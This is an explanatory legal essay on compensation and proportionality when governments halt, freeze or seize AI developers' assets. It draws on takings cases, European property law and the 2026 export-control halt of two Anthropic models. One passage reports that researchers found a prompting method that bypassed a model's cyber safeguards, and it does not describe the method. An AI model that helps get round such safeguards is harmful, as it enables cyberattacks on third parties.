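# Compensation and proportionality when governments halt, freeze or seize AI developers' assets

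## What governments can halt, freeze or seize, and the two questions that follow

When a government decides that an AI system is dangerous, it can act against the system itself, the developer's money, or the chips and files the system needs to run. Any of these actions can cost the developer a great deal, and most legal systems have rules on when the state must compensate for such a loss. Judges developed those rules in cases about roads, breweries, navy boats and diseased cattle, and have had very little occasion to apply them to AI.

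In the simplest case, officials believe that a model could help an attacker break into a power grid, so they order the developer to switch it off. The developer still owns the model and keeps it on its servers, but cannot sell it and loses the income for as long as the order stands. Anthropic lost income this way for nearly three weeks from 12 June 2026, when export restrictions took two of its models offline worldwide, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

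A lawyer splits the dispute in two. May the state do this at all? And if it may, must it pay?

In the United States, separate clauses of the Fifth Amendment (National Constitution Center, *Fifth Amendment*) address the two questions. One forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of property "without due process of law". The next, the Takings Clause, adds "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation", which presupposes that the government may take property and requires it to pay. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023), owners usually bring money claims against the federal government in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award compensation but generally does not order an agency to stop what it is doing. A developer that wants its model back online has to argue elsewhere that the order was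 unlawful. The two questions can overlap, however. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, describes a Massachusetts law on the disclosure of tobacco formulas that a federal appeals court struck down entirely because it gave the companies no way to claim compensation.

European human rights law separates the two questions less sharply. Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights entitles every "natural or legal person", including companies, to the "peaceful enjoyment of his possessions", but lets states "control the use of property in accordance with the general interest". The article does not mention compensation. However, the *Guide on Article 1 of Protocol No. 1* (2025), from the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, explains that the judges consider whether the owner was compensated when they decide whether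 a measure strikes a fair balance between the public and the owner. A lack of compensation can therefore make an otherwise lawful measure unlawful.

### Three kinds of measure, six kinds of asset

A halt is an order to stop training, running or offering an AI system, but the owner keeps the system. A freeze stops an owner from moving, selling or spending assets, but the owner keeps title to them. In a seizure, the state takes possession, control or ownership of the asset.

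Such orders can reach six main kinds of asset at a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable models. The least familiar are the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who wants to run the model needs its weights and its code. Trade secrets here are the training methods, data recipes and know-how that the company keeps from its rivals.

| Asset | Halt | Freeze | Seizure |
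|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer keeps the file but may not run or offer the model | The developer may not sell, license or move the file | The state holds the file, and may delete it or run it |
| Chips and data centres | They stand idle or run other models | The developer may use them but not sell or pledge them | The state removes the machines or takes over the site |
| Trade secrets | They stay secret but go out of date | The developer may not license or sell them | The state learns them |
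| Customer contracts | The developer cannot deliver, and customers may leave | The developer may not transfer them, and payments may stall | The state takes over the service or the right to payment |
| Cash | Untouched, but less comes in | The developer cannot pay staff or suppliers | The money passes to the state |
| Shares | They lose value but stay with their holders | Holders cannot sell | The state becomes an owner of the company |

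The columns overlap more in practice than on paper. A freeze on cash can shut down a model that the order doesn't name, because the developer can't pay for the electricity to run it. A halt on one model leaves the chips free to run another, so the developer recovers part of its loss.

Unlike impounding a lorry, seizing model weights by copying them leaves the developer able to use them exactly as before. But the developer loses its exclusive hold on the file. That matters because, as Musser explains, AI companies protect their weights mainly as trade secrets, and an owner permanently loses a trade secret once the public learns it. A leak from the government's copy could therefore destroy value that the copying itself had left intact.

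*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay in The Cairo Review, describes a range of government control that starts with reporting duties, extends to a say over who may use a model, and ends with formal seizure. It predicts that Washington will not take ownership unless there is a crisis, partly because a direct takeover would raise questions of compensation and constitutional law that could not be settled quickly. However, a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn does mention "potential nationalization". If the essay's forecast is right, most disputes will concern halts and partial controls. These are harder to judge than a takeover, because a company whose data centre has been seized by the army can easily prove that its property was taken.

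### The terms that decide who pays

In US law, a taking is an interference with private property for which the Fifth Amendment requires payment. The Heritage Foundation's *The Takings Clause* gives the example of a house that the government condemns to widen a road. The government starts those proceedings itself and in effect admits that it owes compensation. In a dispute over an AI model, an agency would probably issue a safety order and deny having taken anything, and the developer would have to sue to prove otherwise, which lawyers call inverse condemnation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court still limited the duty to pay to a "direct appropriation" of property in 1871, but over the following century it extended the duty to some regulations that only limit what an owner may do.

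Just compensation is the payment owed for a taking, normally the market value of what the owner lost. A city that takes a house worth $400,000 to build a road owes $400,000, however useful the road turns out to be. The Supreme Court applied this rule in United States v. Causby (1946), one of the opinions collected in Oregon State University's *The Takings Clause*. Bombers flying low over a North Carolina farm had frightened about 150 chickens to death and ended the farm's chicken business. The Court held that the owner's loss, not the taker's gain, determines the payment. By the same rule, a government that seized an AI model and never used it would owe as much as one that put it to use.

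The police power is a state's general power to regulate for health, safety and order, normally without paying those it burdens. For example, if an inspector closes a restaurant kitchen because it has rats, the government owes the restaurant nothing for the lost business.

Compensation can depend far more on which of these labels fits a measure than on how much the owner loses. In 1982 the Supreme Court found a taking where a law made landlords accept about one and a half cubic feet of cable television equipment on their buildings, though this cost them almost nothing. Yet some owners nearly ruined by a safety law have received no compensation.

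European law distinguishes between deprivation of property and control of its use. Deprivation means that the owner loses the property itself, as when a state takes a farmer's field for a railway. Control of use means that the owner keeps the property but may no longer do certain things with it, as when a bar loses its alcohol licence but keeps its building and chairs. The European Court of Human Rights has treated both revoked business licences and frozen bank accounts as control of use, which suggests that it would treat most halts and freezes of AI assets the same way. However, the judges look past the form of a measure to its real effects, and a set of restrictions can be so severe that it amounts to deprivation. The classification matters for compensation because deprivation without a payment reasonably related to the property's value is normally a violation, whereas in cases of control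 of use, a lack of payment is only one factor among several.

A measure is proportionate if it has a legitimate aim, can advance that aim, goes no further than needed, and does not burden the owner excessively. A food agency that finds one spoiled batch of milk may recall the batch, but it would find it hard to justify closing the dairy for a year.

### Public burdens and private dangers

A developer's lawyer will cite Armstrong v. United States (1960) early. The Rice Shipbuilding Corporation had contracted to build eleven personnel boats for the navy and then defaulted. Under the contract, the government took over ten unfinished hulls and the materials and moved them to naval shipyards in other states. Unpaid suppliers had liens on the hulls under Maine law, which gave them a right to collect their debts out of the boats' value. Once the United States owned the boats, the suppliers could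 not enforce their liens, because the government is immune from such suits. Six of the nine justices held that the government had taken the liens and owed the suppliers the value of those liens. Justice Hugo Black explained, in the opinion as reprinted by Oregon State University, that the Takings Clause exists to stop government from forcing "some people alone to bear public burdens" which in fairness the whole public should carry.

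That sentence readily fits a halted model, since everyone gets the safety and one company's shareholders pay for it, but it is broader than the decision. Black accepted that not every loss the government causes is a taking, and that the line is difficult to draw. He also gave weight to the government's profit, since it had destroyed the liens "for its own advantage" and obtained boats free of debt. An agency that switches off a model gains no comparable property, while one that seizes the weights and runs them for its own purposes is much closer to the navy's position.

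The rival principle is that nobody owns a right to endanger others. Its classic statement is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1887 decision in *Mugler v. Kansas*. Kansas had banned making and selling alcoholic drink, except for medical, scientific and mechanical purposes, and went to court to close a brewery that Ziebold & Hagelin had built when brewing was legal. The brewers' counsel put the damage at $55,000 on a property worth $60,000, but they received no compensation. The Court reasoned that all property comes with an "implied obligation" not to use it in ways that injure the community, so a ban on a harmful use takes away nothing the owner ever had. It distinguished an earlier case in which a dam had flooded a man's land, because the state had in effect made that land serve a public project, while the brewers kept their buildings and could sell them or use them for anything lawful.

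The U.S. Supreme Court stated a limit to this principle in the same opinion. Judges must look at the substance of a law, and calling it a safety law does not protect it if it has "no real or substantial relation" to health, morals or safety. The justices nonetheless deferred heavily to Kansas. A developer could fairly argue that an agency order against a single company, based on evidence gathered in a week, deserves less deference than Kansas's constitutional amendment and statute, which bound every brewer in the state.

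A developer whose model really would have helped attackers resembles the brewers in Mugler, and one whose model the state wants to use resembles the boat suppliers in Armstrong. Neither case settles what happens after a mistaken halt, where the stated danger turns out not to have existed or to have been much smaller than officials thought. The officials may have acted reasonably on what they knew, but the developer was not endangering anybody, and it alone bore the loss from a precaution taken for the public. The reasoning in Mugler does not obviously apply, because it rests on a harmful use. Armstrong does not clearly help the developer either, since the government gained nothing it could keep.

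### An example firm and the order of steps

An invented developer, the example firm, can illustrate these ideas. It is worth $100 billion and owns chips worth $8 billion and a newest model worth $20 billion that earns $50 million a day. If the government halts that model, $30 million a day of those earnings moves to the firm's older models, and the firm saves $5 million a day in computing. Its net loss is $15 million a day (50 − 30 − 5).

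A halt of twenty days therefore costs the firm $300 million. If the firm counted only the newest model's lost sales, it would claim $1 billion, more than three times as much. The true loss is 1.5 per cent of the model's value and 0.3 per cent of the firm's, and the firm's lawyers will prefer the first fraction while the government's will prefer the second. If the government took the chips instead, compensation would start from their market value of $8 billion, and it would be hard to argue that the chips were dangerous in themselves, since they run the older models just as well.

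An official drafting an order, a judge reviewing it and a lawyer attacking it can all work through such a case in the same sequence:

1. Find the legal power behind the order. Without one the order is unlawful however real the danger, and in Strasbourg that failure alone usually decides the case.
2. Identify the property. The firm plainly owns its chips. Whether it owns tomorrow's $50 million, in the sense that property law protects, is much less clear.
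3. Classify the measure: a taking or an exercise of the police power in the United States, a deprivation or a control of use in Europe. Foreign investors may have a further claim for expropriation, the term in investment treaties for taking an investment or destroying its value by regulation.
4. Test proportionality. Perhaps a repair to the model's safeguards, or a limit on who could use it, would have dealt with the danger.
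5. Check the procedure. At $15 million a day, a right to a hearing is worth a good deal less if the hearing comes after six months.
6. Work out the sum, which for the twenty-day halt could be $300 million, some other figure, or nothing.
7. Judge the rule that produced this result, or draft a better one, and decide in particular who should bear the cost of a mistaken halt.

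## Finding the legal power behind an order

An order to switch off a model must be authorized by a statute or the constitution. If it isn't, a court can strike it down even if the government has offered to pay. But that doesn't compensate the developer for its losses. Suppose the example firm's newest model stays off for sixty days before a judge finds that the order had no legal basis. The firm can run its model again, but it has lost $900 million. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute for challenging federal agencies, doesn't let courts award damages. The firm's remaining option is a takings claim, but it isn't obvious that an official who had no power to act can take property on the government's behalf.

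### Steel mills and a hotel

The leading American case is Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer (1952). That April, during the Korean War and hours before a steel strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize and run most of the country's steel mills. Two statutes let the president seize property under certain conditions. The government admitted that it had not met them, and it called the procedure in one of the statutes, the Defense Production Act, too cumbersome for the crisis. Six of the nine justices held the seizure unlawful. Justice Black reasoned that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither granted it.

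The government had argued that the companies should accept the seizure and sue for compensation. Black disagreed, partly because earlier decisions made it doubtful that owners could recover anything for property that officials had taken unlawfully. Justice William O. Douglas argued in a concurring opinion that only Congress can authorise a seizure, because the government must pay for what it seizes and only Congress can raise the money.

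In 1916 Britain's War Office took over De Keyser's Royal Hotel in London to house staff of the Royal Flying Corps. It told the owners that they could apply for a payment as a favour but had no right to one. The Crown relied on the royal prerogative, the powers that ministers exercise in the monarch's name without a statute. In 1920 the owners won compensation in the House of Lords, which held that the Defence Act 1842 already covered such seizures and required payment, and that the Crown could not avoid that condition by relying on an older power. An official with two possible powers therefore can't simply choose the one that doesn't require compensation.

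### The halt of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable that bypassed some of its safeguards. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that senior officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the models voluntarily, and that he refused.

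At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Effective immediately, the company needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

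The letter did not forbid Americans to use Fable. If anyone claimed compensation for the halt, government lawyers could argue that Anthropic's lack of nationality checks caused the losses from cutting off Americans. Anthropic could answer that the order took effect immediately and left no time to build such checks.

The two sides described the danger very differently. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export control bureau, told a House committee that the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic maintained that Fable had only found some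 software flaws that weaker models could also find. In one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

Anthropic has an interest in those results, though it has published far more detail than the government has. By its account, the episode comes close to a mistaken halt. But Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, explains why the tests may not settle the matter. Haiku's success is nearly a complete answer if officials ask what a model adds to the tools attackers already have, but it is irrelevant if they ask only whether the model has a dangerous capability. Hoefer thinks the second approach deserves to be taken seriously because nobody can recall a capability once it has spread.

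The government withdrew the controls in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic offer Mythos without a licence to listed organisations, which Lau and colleagues count as roughly 100 companies, agencies and national laboratories. On 30 June he lifted them for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

In return, Anthropic had to agree to detect and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving either model, according to Cyber Security News (2026). The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company fell short or circumstances changed. Anthropic also trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and it offered officials earlier access to new models, staff to help test them, and a "significant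 compute allocation". A developer losing money every day has little leverage to ask for compensation in such a negotiation, even if the order's legal basis is weak.

### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, allows the department to notify a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The department has often sent chip companies letters giving such notice about particular Chinese customers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign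 person regardless of country.

It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. Someone in Toronto who uses Fable sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, while the weights stay where they are. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the export control bureau issued opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and Mayer Brown found all three still on the bureau's website in June. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not go that far. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the bureau also explained in 2016 that having potential access to a technology doesn't count as receiving it.

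The government could reply that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the original code. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers a different theory more plausible. If Fable writes attack code for a user abroad, the code itself may be controlled technology, and it certainly leaves the country. But this theory justifies a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters fail to stop such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they do.

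The government's case is strongest for foreign employees who can handle the weights directly. An order limited to them would have disrupted Anthropic's research without affecting its customers. Commerce may therefore have had clear authority for only a small part of what it did.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also wrote to Lutnick on 18 June, asking whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 Act. The Office of Rep. Liccardo published their letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Kessler later testified that export-control letters of this kind don't need the sign-off from other departments that licence applications do. That answers the question about other agencies but not the one about public notice.

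A judge might never have decided any of this, because Congress exempted export controls from the judicial review chapter of the Administrative Procedure Act. A developer therefore can't bring the ordinary claim that an agency acted arbitrarily or misread its statute. It may still raise constitutional claims, or argue that officials acted entirely outside their powers, but the Supreme Court observed in Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas (2025) that the second argument rarely succeeds.

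Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June, asking the court to vacate the order and signalling that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it had built into its own product, and that the government had exceeded its statutory powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It dropped the suit once access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court therefore did not rule on whether access is an export.

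As far as public reports show, neither Anthropic nor any customer has claimed compensation for the halt. They have six years to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. Meanwhile, the power remains largely effective without a court's approval. Kessler told the committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't voluntarily share new models with the government.

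### Forcing a developer to supply, or refusing to buy

Four months before the halt, the Pentagon had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude on the military's terms. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he would invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. The Act dates from the Korean War, when Truman's lawyers found its seizure procedure too cumbersome.

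Congress let that seizure procedure lapse in 1953. Title I of the Act still gives the president several powers to direct production, which Rozenshtein (2026) examines individually in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. The president's power to put the government's orders ahead of everyone else's is well established in law. Applied to Claude, it would give the government the same service that other customers get, but sooner. The president can also make a company accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions that he chooses. The government has seldom used the allocation power since the Korean War, and its limits are uncertain.

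Much then depends on whether the government wants an existing product or a new one. If Anthropic only had to drop the usage limits from its contract, the weights would stay the same, and officials could call this the same product on different terms. Anthropic would say that it doesn't sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power favours the government here. Retraining Claude to remove its safety limits would look much more like making a new product, and under the Commerce Department's regulations a company may normally refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. As of February, the Act's latest extension ran only to September 2026, so officials would first need to check that it is still in force.

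Hegseth instead directed the Pentagon on 27 February to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that allows the department to exclude a company from defence contracts. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This was not a halt, because Anthropic could still sell to everyone else.

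The litigation that followed shows how much the choice of statute can matter. The Pentagon had made two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 in March and held in August that it was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that this law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so a supplier that restricts its product can be a risk even if it means well. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California decision, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge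 Karen LeCraft Henderson, in dissent, thought that the law did not reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Anthropic's losses have mattered in Washington mainly as a reason to suspend the designation while the case ran. Anthropic estimated that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. In April the judges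 refused to suspend the designation, and described the stakes for Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

No federal statute was written to halt an AI model, although several bills would create such a power. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) surveys the powers officials could use in the meantime. The table lists the most relevant powers and the supply-chain laws, and shows whether each statute provides for payment.

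| Power | What officials can order | Payment under the statute |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | A licence requirement for exports, which in June 2026 became a halt | None |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A freeze on property in which foreigners have an interest | None |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Priority supply, compulsory contracts and allocation | The contract price |
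| Communications Act of 1934, section 606(c) | Shutdown or takeover of electronic devices, possibly including servers, in a national emergency | Just compensation |
| Supply-chain laws | Exclusion from government contracts | None |

The Communications Act seems the closest fit for switching off a data centre, and it provides for just compensation when the government uses or controls the equipment. Bullock and colleagues thought officials were unlikely to use it. The export rules became their preferred tool instead, but those rules don't provide for compensation. An owner seeking compensation for a halt under them has to rely on the Fifth Amendment.

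### When an unlawful order can still be a taking

If a court held that access to Fable was not an export, Anthropic would have shown that the order was unlawful, but it might also have weakened its claim for compensation. In Hooe v. United States (1910), the Supreme Court reasoned that an officer who takes property without authority from Congress does not act for the government, so the government owes nothing. Black mentioned this doubt in the steel case. Applied strictly, the rule rewards agencies for overreaching, because the more clearly an order exceeds the statute, the less likely the government is to owe compensation.

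The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, narrowed the rule in Del-Rio Drilling v. United States (1998). Several companies held federal oil and gas leases on reservation land in Utah, and the Interior Department would not let them drill without the Ute tribe's consent. The companies said that the department had misread the law and in effect taken their leases. The Federal Circuit rejected the trial court's view that they could not call the department's conduct unlawful and claim a taking at the same time. It held that, for the purposes of a takings claim, officials act with authority when they work within the general scope of their duties or try in good faith to carry out an act of Congress, even if they get the law wrong. A claim fails for lack of authority only if Congress expressly prohibited the conduct or it fell outside the official's normal duties.

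Darby Development v. United States (2024) applied this to a national emergency. During the pandemic the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, barred landlords from evicting many tenants who could not pay their rent. In 2021 the Supreme Court found it virtually certain that the agency had exceeded its powers. Landlords claimed compensation, but the trial court dismissed their case because the moratorium was unauthorised. The Federal Circuit revived it by two votes to one, holding that issuing orders to control disease is part of the agency's ordinary work and that the agency had acted in good faith under a public health statute. The court also held that the landlords had adequately alleged a physical taking, since they had to go on housing tenants they were otherwise entitled to evict.

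That second holding is contested. In GHP Management v. City of Los Angeles, the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar claim over an eviction moratorium, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in June 2025. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wanted to hear the case and cited Darby as part of a split among the appeals courts. The split concerns what counts as a taking and does not affect Darby's reasoning about unlawful orders.

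Under that reasoning, Anthropic could probably meet this first requirement. The Commerce Department routinely decides who needs an export licence, and Lutnick cited an act of Congress, so a mistake about the word "export" would not make his letter unauthorised. Truman's seizure would be a harder case, because he was not acting under a statute. If Anthropic showed that officials had used export law to punish it, as Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had done with its designation, it would have a better chance of overturning the order. But that proof could weaken its claim for compensation, because the government could then deny that anyone had been carrying out an act of Congress in good faith.

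A developer also has to decide which suit to bring first. The Court of Federal Claims generally cannot hear a claim while the same claimant has an earlier suit over substantially the same facts pending in another court. A firm losing $15 million a day will normally want the order lifted first, so it may have to wait until that case ends before it can seek compensation.

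## Deciding which of a developer's assets count as property

A developer has to show that it owned something the Takings Clause protects before the Court of Federal Claims asks whether the government took it. The Constitution doesn't define property, so judges look to other law, usually state law, to determine what rights the owner already held.

Chips should be easy to classify as property, and buildings are easier still. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), California raisin growers challenged a scheme that made them hand part of their crop to the government. The Supreme Court held that the duty to pay for a physical seizure covers movable goods as well as land, and there is no obvious reason to treat chips differently from raisins. However, many developers rent their computing from cloud companies. If the army took over a rented data centre, the claim for the machines would belong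 to the cloud company, and the developer would have only a contract that its supplier could no longer perform.

### Why weights are trade secrets

The firm's newest model is worth more than twice as much as its chips, but its legal status is less certain. Copyright requires a human author, but weights, as Musser points out, come out of a mathematical training process. Copyright can cover the code that engineers write themselves. A patent needs a specific invention that the applicant can define, not an abstract idea such as a new model architecture. Much of a model's advantage over others comes from the choice of data, the scale of computing and accumulated know-how, which would be hard to describe in a patent application. An inventor also has to publish the details to get a patent, and few developers would want to publish their weights.

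Trade secret law fits better because it protects information regardless of how it was created. The owner must have kept the information secret and gain an advantage over competitors from the secrecy. The property right therefore depends on how the owner behaves. A developer that lets anyone download its weights has no trade secret in them, and if a developer's security is careless, the government's lawyers can argue that it didn't keep its weights secret.

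### A promise of secrecy

The main authority for treating such secrets as constitutional property is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted to register its pesticides. Congress later allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to use one company's data when considering a rival's application, and to publish much of the data. The Court held that the Takings Clause protects a trade secret if state law, in this case Missouri's, treats it as property. It rejected the agency's argument that Congress had overridden state property law, because the Takings Clause would have no force if Congress could do that.

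Even so, Monsanto had a possible claim for only some of its data, depending on when it had submitted them.

| Date of submission | What the law provided at the time | Could later use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No rule on what the agency could do with the data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy and exclusive use for data that qualified as trade secrets | Yes |
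| From 1 October 1978 | Limited periods of exclusive use and payment by rivals, with public disclosure of most safety data | No |

The justices asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each batch of data. Between 1972 and 1978, Monsanto could rely on the government's explicit guarantee of secrecy, although it had to seek payment through arbitration before it could sue. After 1978, it knew from the statute what the agency would do with the data and kept submitting it in exchange for the right to sell pesticides. The ruling on data submitted before 1972 is the hardest to explain, because no law then authorised the agency to disclose the data and a criminal statute punished officials who revealed trade secrets without authority. The majority nonetheless thought a company in such a closely regulated industry could not count on secrecy without an express promise. Justice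 Sandra Day O'Connor did not join that part of the opinion.

A developer that gives officials early access to a model, as Anthropic offered to do in June 2026, should therefore first get a written promise of secrecy. The Monsanto decision also helps a developer whose weights the government has copied. The U.S. Supreme Court considered it irrelevant that Monsanto could still use its data after disclosure, because the secret's value came from nobody else having it. This reasoning helps less against a halt, which stops the developer from running the model but doesn't give it to a competitor.

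### Forced disclosure

Monsanto chose to submit its data, but a 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report every additive in each brand, in order of quantity. The state could publish the lists if doing so "could reduce risks to public health". The companies guarded their recipes so closely that suppliers disguised the contents of their packages. In the First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), two of the three judges ruled for the companies, for different reasons.

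Judge Juan Torruella weighed three factors: the owner's reasonable expectations, the economic loss, and the character of the government's action. Massachusetts had long protected trade secrets in general, so the companies had at least some reason to expect secrecy. The loss was potentially "tremendous", since brands such as Marlboro were worth billions. The character of the government's action decided the case for him, because the state could destroy the secrets by showing only that publication might help. He pointed out that Texas collected full lists in confidence and that Minnesota required disclosure only of certain harmful additives.

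Judge Bruce Selya thought this weighing unnecessary. He read Monsanto to mean that if an owner reasonably expects secrecy, the government takes the secret by using or revealing it. Torruella objected that Selya's rule would threaten many safety laws, including one that lets the Environmental Protection Agency release confidential information about chemicals to prevent an unreasonable risk of injury. If a regulator published part of a developer's training method to warn the public, strong evidence of danger might defeat the developer's claim under Torruella's approach, but that evidence would matter little under Selya's rule.

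Massachusetts also argued that the companies could keep their secrets by not selling in the state. Torruella answered that selling a legal product isn't a benefit the government grants, unlike the pesticide registrations in Monsanto. The Supreme Court took a similar view in Horne, where Chief Justice John Roberts observed that raisins "are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack". A government that made disclosure a condition of offering a powerful model would no doubt argue that the model is dangerous, as pesticides are. Musser reports that scholars disagree about whether a licence can require a company to give up its secrets.

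### xAI and its training data

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is trying to use these cases against a California law, AB 2013. The law requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train their generative models. The summary must cover twelve topics, such as where the data came from, whether they include copyrighted material and how the developer cleaned them. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and argued among other things that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation.

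On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, but found that xAI had relied on generalities, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The company had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. It can still try to prove these points later in the case.

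Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that xAI's challenge to California's disclosure law will succeed, because a developer can disclose that it filters its data without revealing how. Hattingh also thinks that investors in such a new industry couldn't reasonably have assumed it would stay unregulated. xAI's position is stronger on older models, because the law covers releases since January 2022 and a developer can't avoid disclosure by withdrawing from California now.

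xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of the company's arguments, as Atkins reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026). Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no decision as of 28 November. The trial court has paused its own proceedings, and developers must still publish their summaries. A defeat for xAI might not matter much for weights. If a regulator demanded the file itself, nobody would have difficulty identifying the secret.

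### Permission to operate and expected profits

Courts rarely treat a licence as property that the government must pay to withdraw, because the holder usually has no right to keep it. In Mitchell Arms v. United States (1993), officials had revoked a gun importer's permits to bring in semi-automatic rifles. The Federal Circuit rejected the importer's claim for compensation because the company's prospects of selling the rifles in the United States had depended entirely on the permits, in a trade that the government closely controlled.

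Anthropic could face the same argument over its lost foreign sales of Fable, if export law covers access to a model. Its American sales are different because no federal law requires a developer to get permission before selling a model to Americans. Torruella's view of the right to sell would help Anthropic on those sales. But the U.S. Supreme Court also wrote in Monsanto that restrictions on marketing a product like a pesticide are among the burdens "we all must bear".

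Expected profits are an even weaker basis for a claim if the developer relies on them alone. In College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid (1999), a due process case about false advertising, the Supreme Court said that the assets of a business, including its goodwill, are property, but that "the activity of making a profit" is not. To claim its $15 million a day, the example firm therefore has to argue that the halt took something it owns, such as the weights, and connect the loss to that.

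### Customers, contracts and patents

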